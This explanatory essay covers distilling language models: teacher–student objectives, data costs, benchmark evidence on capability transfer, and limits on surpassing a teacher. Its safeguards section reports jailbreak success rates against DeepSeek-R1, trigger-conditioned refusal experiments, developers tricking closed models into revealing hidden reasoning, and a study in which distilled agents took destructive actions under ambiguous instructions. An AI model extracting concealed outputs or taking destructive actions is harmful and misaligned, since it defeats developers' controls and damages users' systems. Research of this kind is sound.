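# Distillation from frontier AI models and the spread of capabilities to other developers

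## How one model is trained on another model's outputs

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies routinely distil their own largest models into smaller ones that cost less to run. Developers with less computing power also train on the outputs of models they could not have afforded to build. When such a developer releases a strong model that cost little to train, it may have found a more efficient method. Alternatively, its efficiency may depend on a leading developer that keeps paying for ever larger training runs. In that case, distillation can keep the developer close behind the frontier (the most capable models of the day) but cannot move it past the frontier. Which explanation is right depends partly on what distillation transfers from teacher to student and what the student's developer still has to supply.

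A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its vocabulary often contains more than 100,000 of them. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Developers train such a model in stages. In pretraining, they run it over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the actual next token. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this next-token training on a much smaller set of example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training shifts the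 model towards those that scored well. Unlike SFT, RL does not require anyone to supply good answers, but developers need a way to recognise them and enough computing power for a great many attempts.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The word "distillation" comes from Google researchers who worked on image and speech recognition. Their most accurate classifiers were ensembles (groups of networks whose predictions they averaged) or single very large networks, and both needed too much computation to run for large numbers of users. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to reproduce the large one's full set of probabilities. A label on a training image gives only the correct answer, such as "BMW", while the large network's output also includes probabilities for the wrong answers. It may give "garbage truck" a tiny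 probability that is still many times larger than the one for "carrot", and these ratios reflect how the network generalises.

A well-trained teacher puts nearly all its probability on one answer, however, so these ratios sit among numbers too small to influence the student's training. Hinton and colleagues solved this with a temperature, T. A network computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. If the teacher's logits are vᵢ, its probabilities are

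qᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

The temperature, T, is normally 1. Suppose the logits for car, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 5 and 0. At T = 1, the probabilities are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. At T = 5, they are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which makes the difference between the two wrong answers large enough to train on.

The student computes its own probabilities pᵢ at the same temperature, and training minimises the cross-entropy between the two sets:

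−Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The entropy of the teacher's distribution, H(q), does not depend on the student, so training can lower the total only by lowering the other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ). This divergence measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's and is zero when they match. Where correct labels exist, Hinton and colleagues add an ordinary cross-entropy term for the label, computed at T = 1 and given a lower weight. They also multiply the teacher-matching term by T² to offset the shrinking of its gradients, which scale as 1/T² as the temperature rises. Once trained, the student runs at T = 1.

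On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they adjusted one parameter, which they tuned on the test set itself. The large network's probabilities for images of other digits had carried information about what resembles a 3.

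The method extends directly to language models, because each position in a text is a classification over the vocabulary. Write hₜ for the prompt plus all the tokens before position t. The loss is then

−Σₜ Σₖ q(k | hₜ) log p(k | hₜ)

where k runs over every token in the vocabulary. A developer who has the teacher's weights can compute all the q values in one pass over the text. A customer who reaches the teacher through an API, the interface that takes requests and returns outputs, usually cannot. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay from February 2026, the technical form of distillation is impossible with API models because they do not expose the information it needs. Researchers have a name for this situation: Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, call it the black-box setting,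 in which the teacher's sampled text is all the student's developer ever sees.

A second obstacle is that matching probabilities token by token requires the teacher and student to split text into the same tokens, as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out in *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training (the stages after pretraining). Models from different companies usually split text differently. Researchers have devised ways around the mismatch, but it is part of the reason the technical form of distillation is used mainly within one company's family of models.

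### Training on the teacher's text

What an API does sell is text, and most people who now speak of distillation mean training on that text. The student's developer collects an answer y from the teacher and minimises

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | hₜ)

This is the ordinary SFT loss. The training code is the same whether a person or a model wrote the answer.

Training on a teacher's text is more closely related to the 2015 objective than it looks. Ideally the student would match the teacher's distribution over whole answers, but that requires summing over every possible answer, which is infeasible. Lambert traces the usual shortcut to Kim and Rush, who in 2016 replaced the sum with a single high-probability output from the teacher. Developers today more often sample the teacher's outputs. Averaged over many samples, the loss above equals the cross-entropy between the teacher's and the student's distributions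 over answers, so minimising it still moves the student's distribution towards the teacher's. Learning from samples is less efficient than learning from the teacher's probabilities directly, because sampled text shows the student only one token drawn from those probabilities at each position.

Small datasets of short answers were enough for early distillation. In 2023 a Stanford group built Alpaca by fine-tuning one of Meta's small open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) on an OpenAI model's answers to 52,000 prompts. By Lambert's count, the dataset had roughly 10 million tokens, or about 190 per prompt. OpenThoughts 3, a public dataset from 2025, has about 10 billion tokens in 1.2 million examples, or more than 8,000 per example.

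Most of that growth in length consists of reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. If the answer to a competition problem is 204, a student model trained on the answer alone gets a target of one or two tokens, which doesn't show how to solve the problem. A trace supplies thousands of target tokens, each a small step from the text just before it that even a modest model can learn to predict. The trace also demonstrates the habits that make long reasoning work, which are trying a method, checking the result and going back. At test time, the student can write its own traces and reach answers it could not have guessed in one step.

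Developers could train small models on reasoning traces once Gemini, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 showed users their reasoning, according to *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025). Google later hid Gemini's traces. The likely reason is fear of distillation, according to Lambert in Interconnects, who also notes that closed APIs in general have stopped returning traces. Some developers now try to trick closed models into revealing the hidden text, and US companies accuse Chinese competitors of this, among other things. Others switch to open-weight teachers, whose traces nobody can withhold.

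### From prompts to a finished student

Guha and colleagues also give an unusually full public account of a distillation pipeline. They ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to find the best choice at each step. For each experiment, they built a dataset of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same student model on it, and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters.

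The team began by comparing 62 sources of questions to use as prompts. Some questions came from forums and contests and others were written by language models, and neither kind had a consistent advantage. The individual source did matter, and the best code source left the student model 17 points ahead of the worst. A mixture of sixteen sources gave a lower average score (36.4) than the two best code sources (41.3). The team then selected hard questions from the sources it kept. For code, it chose the questions that a cheap model rated most difficult, and for mathematics and science, those that drew the longest answers from a cheap model.

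Guha and colleagues asked the teacher model each question sixteen times. In their tests, many answers to fewer questions taught the student about as well as single answers to many questions, and sometimes slightly better. This is consistent with treating text as samples from a distribution, since repeated answers to one prompt show more of the teacher's distribution. It also means that a developer with few good questions can enlarge a dataset sixteenfold by asking each one repeatedly. Students of QwQ-32B, a smaller Alibaba model, did better on average than students of DeepSeek-R1, the strongest teacher available, even though DeepSeek-R1 itself outscored QwQ-32B by 8 to 23 points on three of the benchmarks. The team used QwQ-32B for the final dataset.

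Developers commonly discard answers that fail a check at this point, but here filtering gave almost no benefit. In mathematics, training on randomly selected answers gave an average score of 41.6, while training on an equal number verified by a GPT model gave 40.0. Filtering did no better in code and science, and the team dropped the step. A developer can evidently get useful training data from a teacher model without being able to tell which of its answers are right, at least in these subjects and at this scale.

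The final dataset contained 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. Supervised fine-tuning on this dataset, without any reinforcement learning, produced OpenThinker3-7B, which scored 53% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition.

Many developers then apply RL to the distilled model. Guha and colleagues include one example in their comparison, AceReason, which Nvidia made by applying RL to a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The distilled model averaged 42.9 across twelve benchmarks, and AceReason averaged 52.9. At this stage, the teacher's stored text no longer substitutes for computing power. The student has to generate its own attempts, because training adjusts the probabilities of what the student itself wrote, and generation uses most of the computing power in RL. Interconnects gives this as the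 main reason distillation from a stronger model has become harder to rely on, since the best models now need RL at scale and no amount of another model's answers can replace it.

### Other jobs for a teacher

A teacher can also contribute to RL by writing tasks rather than answers for the student to copy. Given a few seed examples, a strong model can produce new programming problems, along with tests that a correct solution must pass, and the student then practises on them. The student need not be trained to imitate any of the teacher's prose, so it may not resemble the teacher in style at all.

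The teacher can also grade the student's attempts against a rubric (a list of what a good answer should contain), and the score serves as the reward. This makes RL possible for writing or advice, where no program can check the result. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs $1 to $10 or more, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. The score is text, so any API can supply it, but the developer has to keep querying the teacher throughout the run.

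In a more intensive arrangement, the teacher corrects text that the student writes. This addresses a known weakness of SFT on teacher text. During training the student always continues from a well-written beginning by the teacher, but in use it has to continue from its own. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes this as a mismatch between fixed demonstrations and the histories that a model meets in deployment. One odd token puts the student in a context its training never covered, where another error is more likely. According to a result from imitation learning, if the student errs at a rate ε per step on the teacher's texts, the expected total error over an answer of L steps can grow as εL². Training on the student's own texts, with the teacher's corrections, reduces the growth to εL. Lambert cautions that for language models this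 is more of an analogy than a theorem. It still suggests that the problem is worst for long reasoning and for agents that take hundreds of actions.

On-policy distillation is the remedy. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes what probability it would have given each token, and training minimises

Σₜ Σₖ p(k | hₜ) log [p(k | hₜ) / q(k | hₜ)]

This is again a KL divergence, but the student now writes the text in hₜ, and student and teacher have swapped places in the formula. In the original direction, the loss is large when the student gives low probability to anything the teacher might write, so the student spreads its probability to cover everything. In the reversed direction, the loss is large when the student writes things to which the teacher gives low probability, so the student tends to settle on the teacher's most typical behaviour. In practice developers often skip the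 sum over the vocabulary and give each token the student wrote a reward of log q − log p. If the student gave its token a probability of 0.5, the reward is about −3.9 when the teacher would have given it 0.01, and about +0.6 when the teacher would have given it 0.9. Every token gets its own score, whereas ordinary RL gives one score for a whole answer.

The gain from on-policy distillation can be large. In *MOPD*, a paper from Xiaomi and Peking University, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) used RL to turn copies of a fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model into specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering, then combined the specialists' abilities in one student. On a scale where 0 is the starting model and 1 the specialists, SFT on the specialists' answers reached 0.82 and on-policy distillation 0.94. SFT matched the specialist in instruction following, and nearly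 all of its shortfall came from mathematics and software engineering. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair faults in real software, the starting model scored 35.8%, the SFT student 45.8%, the on-policy distillation student 50.4% and the specialist 51.2%. On-policy distillation also reached its plateau after about 25,000 to 30,000 samples in instruction following and in software engineering, while RL on all the subjects together needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each.

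But this form needs the teacher's probabilities, as the 2015 method did, and Ma and colleagues found that it trains stably only when teacher and student derive from the same model. That suits a company distilling its own specialist models. A follower with only API access has to approximate, and Cui and colleagues describe two ways to do so. One is to have the teacher repeatedly score the student's answers in words, which is expensive. The other is to train a third model, a critic, to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and to reward the student for answers that the critic classifies as the teacher's. The developer then has to query the teacher only once per prompt. However, a critic can become good at separating teacher from student while giving all the student's answers nearly the same score, which leaves RL with little difference in reward to learn from. In an experiment with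 GPT-5 as the teacher, about 8.5% of the groups of answers had a severe form of this problem. A correction proposed by Cui and colleagues cut the share to below 2%.

### What the data costs

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $40 per million output tokens for the company's strongest generally available model. Generating a dataset the size of OpenThoughts 3, which has 10 billion tokens, would therefore cost $400,000. The 1.2 million prompts (at most about 75,000 distinct questions, each answered sixteen times) would add a few thousand dollars, at a few hundred tokens each and an input price of $8 per million. A developer that can wait for the results can use batch processing, which Anthropic's *Pricing* page discounts by half, and pay $200,000. At the prices on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, the same number of tokens would cost $500,000, or $250,000 in batch.

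The dataset costs roughly a thousandth as much as a large frontier training run, and less than a ten-thousandth of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million that year on the final runs for its released models, including GPT-4.5, and about $4.5 billion on computing for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI to put the most expensive single run as of 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

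That ratio understates the full cost of distillation in several ways. The $400,000 covers the teacher's answers but not the student's pretraining, which Alibaba had already paid for in the case of the model that Guha and colleagues used. If each of their 1,000 experiments had needed 31,600 new answers of typical length at the price of Fable 5.2, those answers would have cost around $10 million, many times the price of the final dataset. Larger students also need more data. Olmo 3, a fully open American model, used 20 billion tokens for SFT, and Interconnects considers ten times that amount reasonable, which would cost $8 million at Fable's price. Computing for RL is an additional cost.

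The developer also could not buy quite the same data. Most of the tokens in OpenThoughts 3 are reasoning traces, which closed APIs no longer return, and the terms of use forbid training a competing model on the rest. Price is the weakest of these barriers and is getting weaker. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of any given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If that trend continues, answers as good as those that cost $400,000 today might cost about $30,000 in a year, though the teacher model would no longer be at the frontier by then.

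## Experiments on how much a student gains from its teacher

A few hundred thousand dollars is a low price for a dataset of a teacher's answers only if training on them gives the student much of the teacher's ability. The first careful test suggested that the student gains very little. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated the students' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. On standard benchmarks, however, the students closed little or none of the gap between the original models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's fluent style but not its accuracy, and the raters apparently didn't notice. More imitation data barely helped, but a better base model did,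 so the researchers advised open developers to improve their base models instead of imitating proprietary ones.

Those students learned from short chat answers. Two years later, developers were training students on reasoning traces, and results on reasoning tasks looked quite different.

### What reasoning traces transfer

The best-known results come from the Chinese company DeepSeek and its R1 model. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the company generated 800,000 samples with R1 and used them to fine-tune open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and Meta's Llama family. It applied SFT alone, without any RL. The Qwen2.5 students and their teacher solved these percentages of problems in a single attempt:

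| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 14-billion-parameter student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

Scores fall as the student gets smaller, and they fall faster on harder tests. The smallest student's score was 86% of R1's on MATH-500, a set of competition problems that R1 nearly always solves, but only 36% of R1's on AIME and 26% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing earns 25%. After subtracting that 25% from every score, the largest student's result was 80% of R1's and the smallest student's was 19%.

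R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the largest student does nearly as much computation per token as its teacher. The student has far less room to store facts, however, and its gains disappear on factual recall. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares this student with Alibaba's own version of Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek's student scored much higher on AIME 2024 (70.3% to 15.7%) and GPQA (61.8% to 44.6%), but slightly lower on PopQA (26.7% to 28.0%), which tests recall of facts, many of them obscure. It was also worse at following precise instructions, and much worse on a test of general chat. The 2023 conclusion therefore still seems to hold for knowledge. A few billion tokens of a teacher's reasoning do not appear to supply facts that the student missed in pretraining.

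Guha and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after distillation with their dataset of 1.2 million examples. Its average score on twelve benchmarks rose from 24.0 to 55.3, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 15.0% to 69.0%. Its score on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which demand expert knowledge, fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. Their smaller experiments showed that training on a narrow dataset can improve some skills outside its subject and weaken others. After training on 31,600 of QwQ-32B's answers to mathematics questions, the same model's average score rose from 29 to 53 on two science benchmarks but fell from 17 to 11 on three coding benchmarks.

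Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare. DeepSeek reports 49.1% on GPQA Diamond for its 7-billion-parameter student, while Guha and colleagues measured 33.2% for the same model. That gap is larger than the gap DeepSeek reports between its 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter students.

A developer without a teacher could try to get the same abilities from RL. DeepSeek tested this on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science problems. The resulting model solved 47.0% of AIME 2024, while the distilled one solved 72.6%. It also scored lower on GPQA Diamond (55.0% against 62.1%) and LiveCodeBench (40.2% against 57.2%), and slightly lower on MATH-500 (91.6% against 94.3%). DeepSeek concluded that RL on a small model takes enormous computing power and may still fall short of distillation. It added that going beyond "the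 boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL. The comparison included only one RL recipe, and a better one might narrow the gap. It also didn't count the computing power used to produce the teacher, which DeepSeek had trained with RL on a model about twenty times larger.

R1's weights and traces are public. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested what a customer can get from closed American models. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. They used roughly 5,000 training problems each from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems, and MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 was drawn. For comparison, they trained another copy of the student on the same questions with only the final answers.

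| Training data | GSM8K (% correct) | MATH (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and answers | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Gemini traces | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Claude traces | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| GPT traces | 54.78 | 14.83 |

On GSM8K, almost all of the gain came from the traces. The student trained on answers alone had also learned what a final answer should look like, so the traces must have done more than teach the answer format. They may have brought out an ability to work in steps that the model already had from pretraining, rather than teaching it new mathematics. On MATH, traces added only 0.8 to 5.1 points over answers alone. Harder problems need longer chains of correct steps, and a model with 3 billion parameters probably cannot learn to produce them from 5,000 examples.

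### How much computing power distillation saves

Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) roughly estimates how far distillation offsets a shortage of computing power for developers with a tenth of a leader's compute. It converts benchmark scores into the pretraining compute that models need to reach them. By that measure, distillation from R1 gave the Qwen2.5 students scores that would otherwise have required several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond and multiple orders of magnitude more on MATH.

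The figure for MATH overstates the value of having a teacher. DeepSeek's RL-only model came within three points of the distilled one on MATH-500, so most of the saving there comes from learning to reason at length, which a developer can also achieve with its own RL. The teacher contributed much more on AIME, where the two models were 26 points apart.

For broad capability, Epoch AI looked for cheaper models that keep about 95% of the original model's performance across many tasks, and found two rough cases. One is Olmo 3, whose training included distillation. Epoch AI describes it as outperforming the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers, Ettinger and colleagues, claim only that their 32-billion-parameter model is "narrowing the gap" to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B. Olmo scores higher than Qwen on AIME 2025 (78.1% to 70.9%) and much higher on following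 precise instructions, but lower on LiveCodeBench (83.3% to 90.2%) and GPQA (57.5% to 67.3%). The developers also improved their data selection and RL, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed.

Epoch AI infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that test factual recall.

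These two cases measure different things. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so training a model of the same size on a sixth of the tokens takes about a sixth of the compute. A smaller model saves training compute only if its developer did not offset the smaller size by training it on more tokens, and OpenAI has not published those numbers. Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy and offers only a weak guess that distillation saves several-fold on broad capability, probably less than tenfold, and far more on narrow skills. If the saving were fourfold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would still need 2.5 times as much as it has to match the leader.

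Epoch AI states in a note to its essay that the R1 students learned from R1's full probabilities, but DeepSeek describes ordinary fine-tuning on generated samples. Because APIs sell text, the evidence is in this respect more relevant to followers than Epoch AI suggests. Epoch AI estimates the dataset at about 4 billion tokens, which would cost $160,000 at the price of Claude Fable 5.2 if Anthropic's API returned full reasoning traces. Epoch AI also doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same breadth.

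### A scaling law for distillation

The most systematic measurements concern pretraining, where developers have long used scaling laws to predict a model's quality from its size and data. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, derived an equivalent for distillation. The team, mostly at Apple, trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. It measured each model's loss, the cross-entropy on text that the model had not seen, where lower is better. With ordinary training, a model with N parameters and D training tokens reaches a loss of

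L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. For a student with Nₛ parameters, trained on Dₛ tokens by a teacher whose own loss is Lₜ, the researchers found

Lₛ = Lₜ + (1/Lₜ^c₀) × [1 + (Lₜ/(d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/Nₛ^α′ + B/Dₛ^β′)^γ′

L₀ is the loss that the same student would reach with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for imperfect imitation. The last factor reduces the penalty as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, so a student with unlimited size and training tokens would match its teacher. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through Lₜ. The fitted law predicted students' losses to within about 1%, including the losses of some students stronger than those used for the fit.

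A teacher can be too strong because the factors containing Lₜ grow as the teacher improves and Lₜ falls. If a better teacher lowers Lₜ by 0.10 but raises the penalty by 0.13, the student's loss ends up 0.03 higher than it would have been with the weaker teacher. Researchers call this the capacity gap. In every case that Busbridge and colleagues examined, a more capable teacher's probabilities were harder for the student to match, and eventually this difficulty hurt the student more than the teacher's better predictions helped it. The gap depends on how well each model learns, not just on its size. The ratio Lₜ/L₀ compares the two models, and the penalty changes from one power law to another when this ratio equals d₁.

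Whether distillation is worthwhile also depends on who pays for the teacher. Let F(N) be the computation that a model of size N needs to process one token. The total cost is approximately

3F(Nₛ)Dₛ + F(Nₜ)Dₛ + 3F(Nₜ)Dₜ

The terms are the compute used to train the student, run the teacher over the student's data, and train the teacher on its own Dₜ tokens. When Busbridge and colleagues counted the teacher's training, ordinary training always produced a better student than distillation for the same total compute. Distillation is more efficient only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and only up to a limit on student compute that rises with the student's size. Given enough data and compute, ordinary training matches or beats distillation.

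A follower that distils from a leader's model is in the favourable case, because the leader has already done the computation in the third term, which is training the teacher. A follower that had to train a teacher only to produce one student would do better to train the student directly. Even when the teacher already exists, running one ten times the student's size over all the student's data takes, by the formula, about three times as much computation as training the student.

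These results do not apply directly to distillation through an API. The students learned from the teacher's full probabilities over hundreds of billions of tokens, whereas a follower usually buys a few billion tokens of sampled text and trains on them after pretraining. A lower loss on web text also does not mean that a model can solve competition problems. The conclusion about who pays for the teacher probably applies to API distillation better than the fitted numbers do.

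### The best teacher is often not the strongest model

The capacity gap is one possible reason why QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 for the student model that Guha and colleagues trained, though nobody has shown that the same mechanism applies to training on text. Another possible reason is that Alibaba built both QwQ-32B and the student, so QwQ-32B's text may be easier for the student to predict.

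A poorly matched teacher can make a student worse. The researchers also tried Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, as the teacher. After training on its answers to coding questions, the student averaged 0.5 on the coding benchmarks, far below the 17 it had scored before any of this training. The student averaged 29.5 with QwQ-32B as the teacher and 27.2 with DeepSeek-R1. A developer therefore has to test candidate teachers on its own student rather than rely on the teachers' benchmark scores.

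The Llama-3.2-3B experiments fit the same pattern. In their main tests, Allouah and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 as the teacher. It is free to download and much weaker than the GPT, Claude and Gemini models they also tested. After training on its traces, Llama-3.2-3B scored about 57% on GSM8K and 15% on MATH. Traces from the three commercial models led to scores of 52% to 55% on GSM8K and 12% to 16% on MATH, so for a student this small, the free teacher was as good as the paid ones.

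These comparisons of teachers weaken the idea that a follower must always have access to the newest closed model, but only for small students. The students had 3 or 7 billion parameters, and none was close to the frontier. A follower trying to match the world's best models would be training a far larger student, which would gain much less from a small open-weight teacher.

### Safeguards, refusals and censorship

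Developers train frontier models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making weapons. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models and warned that models built this way are unlikely to keep such safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the warning because it sells the models that the companies allegedly copied, but experiments support much of the warning.

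Some safeguards run outside the model, so a student cannot acquire them by training on the model's answers. DeepSeek, for example, runs R1 behind a separate filter that looks for risky keywords and has a second model review the flagged conversations. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 alone gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of risky questions, or 85.9% when the prompts included a jailbreak (wording designed to get around refusals). With the filter running, the rates were 8.5% and 4.3%.

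Refusals that are part of the model's own behaviour may not transfer either. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers of up to 4 billion parameters to refuse any request containing a certain trigger and to behave normally otherwise. The teachers refused 99% to 100% of requests with the trigger. The researchers then trained students on the teachers' answers to ordinary prompts. Students trained on sampled text refused about 1% of triggered requests on average, hardly more than before training. Students trained on the teachers' full probabilities for the same kind of prompt refused 57.5% on average, and one refused 85.5%.

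Knowledge transferred more readily through the same sampled text. Mansurov and colleagues fine-tuned other teachers on benchmark questions, and students trained on those teachers' answers to unrelated prompts improved on GPQA from an average of 26.3% to 31.1%. The results probably differ because fine-tuning on a benchmark changes a model's output in many places, while a conditional rule has no visible effect until something triggers it. A safeguard is also a conditional rule, so a follower that asks a teacher only about mathematics and code will collect almost no examples of it refusing to help with a weapon. The comparison is imperfect, though, because an artificial trigger is much simpler than a safety policy.

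A test of political censorship gave a similar result. CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a student, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, on outputs from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which either refuses politically sensitive questions about China or answers them in China's favour, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. The student did not pick up the censorship, CTGT reported in a post on the forum Hacker News titled *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. CTGT examines AI models for high-risk uses, so it stands to gain if companies feel able to adopt students of Chinese models. The training data also contained nothing sensitive about China, and one commenter called the result self-evident for that reason. The test shows that censorship need not spread through data on other subjects, but it did not cover training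 data that include the censored topics.

Anthropic's claim is therefore plausible for a follower that collects only task data, but even if the student loses the teacher's safeguards, its developer can add new ones. DeepSeek added safeguards to R1 by training a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. Whether a distilled model is dangerous depends heavily on whether its developer adds safeguards and, if the model is open-weight, whether users keep them.

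Broader tendencies follow a different pattern from refusals. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares reasoning models produced by distillation with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. On harmless prompts, the distilled models agreed with stereotypes more often (10.5% versus 4.9%) and were slightly more toxic (20.3% versus 17.7%). But they were better at protecting private information, leaking it 49.7% of the time in one test designed to extract it, compared with 96.5% for the instruction-tuned models.

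A student can pick up unwanted habits from its teacher even after researchers try to remove them from the training data. In experiments on AI agents with up to 32 billion parameters, *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that students of an unsafe teacher became more inclined to take destructive actions when their instructions were ambiguous, although the researchers had cleaned the training data. The students still mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. They did not pick up a habit that depended on a trigger, but the researchers had instilled it only weakly in the teacher. The researchers recommend testing how both teacher and student behave in ambiguous situations, because inspecting the training data would not have revealed the problem.

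## Experiments on whether a student can surpass its teacher

All four Qwen2.5 students that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored below R1 on every test. A simple argument implies that imitation could not have taken them past R1, because the distillation loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. A larger student, more data or longer training can make the match closer, but an exact copy of a teacher that solves 40% of a set of problems would also solve 40%.

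The limit that a teacher places on its student is easiest to see when the student is the larger model. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) used a model with 4 billion parameters to teach one with 8 billion. The teacher, which they had trained with RL, averaged 38.7% on four sets of competition mathematics problems. Under ordinary on-policy distillation, the student improved quickly from 26.0%, then levelled off near the teacher's score, averaging 39.4% over the course of training. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much the same with models of equal size in *Learning beyond Teacher*. Their student scored 46.5% in mathematics, compared with 46.0% for its teacher, and 60.8% in programming, compared with 61.2%.

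The argument that a student cannot surpass its teacher applies only if the student learns solely from one teacher's probabilities and then answers exactly as that teacher would. Students that clearly surpassed their teachers used something besides one teacher's probabilities.

### Real text alongside the teacher's predictions

Hinton and colleagues trained their student on correct labels as well as on the teacher's probabilities. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, did the same in pretraining, where the correct label is the actual next token. Their loss is

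(1 − α) × (loss on the actual next token) + α × (divergence from the teacher's probabilities)

The main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. A teacher with only 0.7 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens of training still raised the student's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks by a relative 1.3%, or about half a percentage point. A teacher identical to the student except for its random seed raised it by 1.5%.

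The extra signal came from the real text. With the 0.7-billion-parameter teacher, the best α (the weight on imitating the teacher) was 0.2, leaving 0.8 on predicting the actual next token. Pure imitation generally did worse than a mixture. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) interprets the real labels as evidence and the teacher's predictions as a prior, an initial estimate that the evidence corrects. Even a rough prior can help when evidence is limited.

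This is a weaker example of a student surpassing its teacher than it sounds, because the student already beat the small teacher without distillation (40.1% to 37.8%). Distillation from that teacher also made the student slightly worse at predicting text. A teacher of the student's own size, trained on six times as much data, produced a much larger gain of 4.3%, but the student still reached only about 42%, below the teacher's 43.2%. The set-up looks more like a leading developer using its previous model to help train its next one than like a follower learning from a leader.

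### Rewards for correct answers

In reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics or code, a program checks the student's answers, so the teacher's ability does not limit the student's score. Developers can add the reward from these checks to the imitation loss, but the two conflict once the student finds a better answer than the teacher's. Newer methods use the teacher to guide RL, or use RL to decide how far to follow the teacher.

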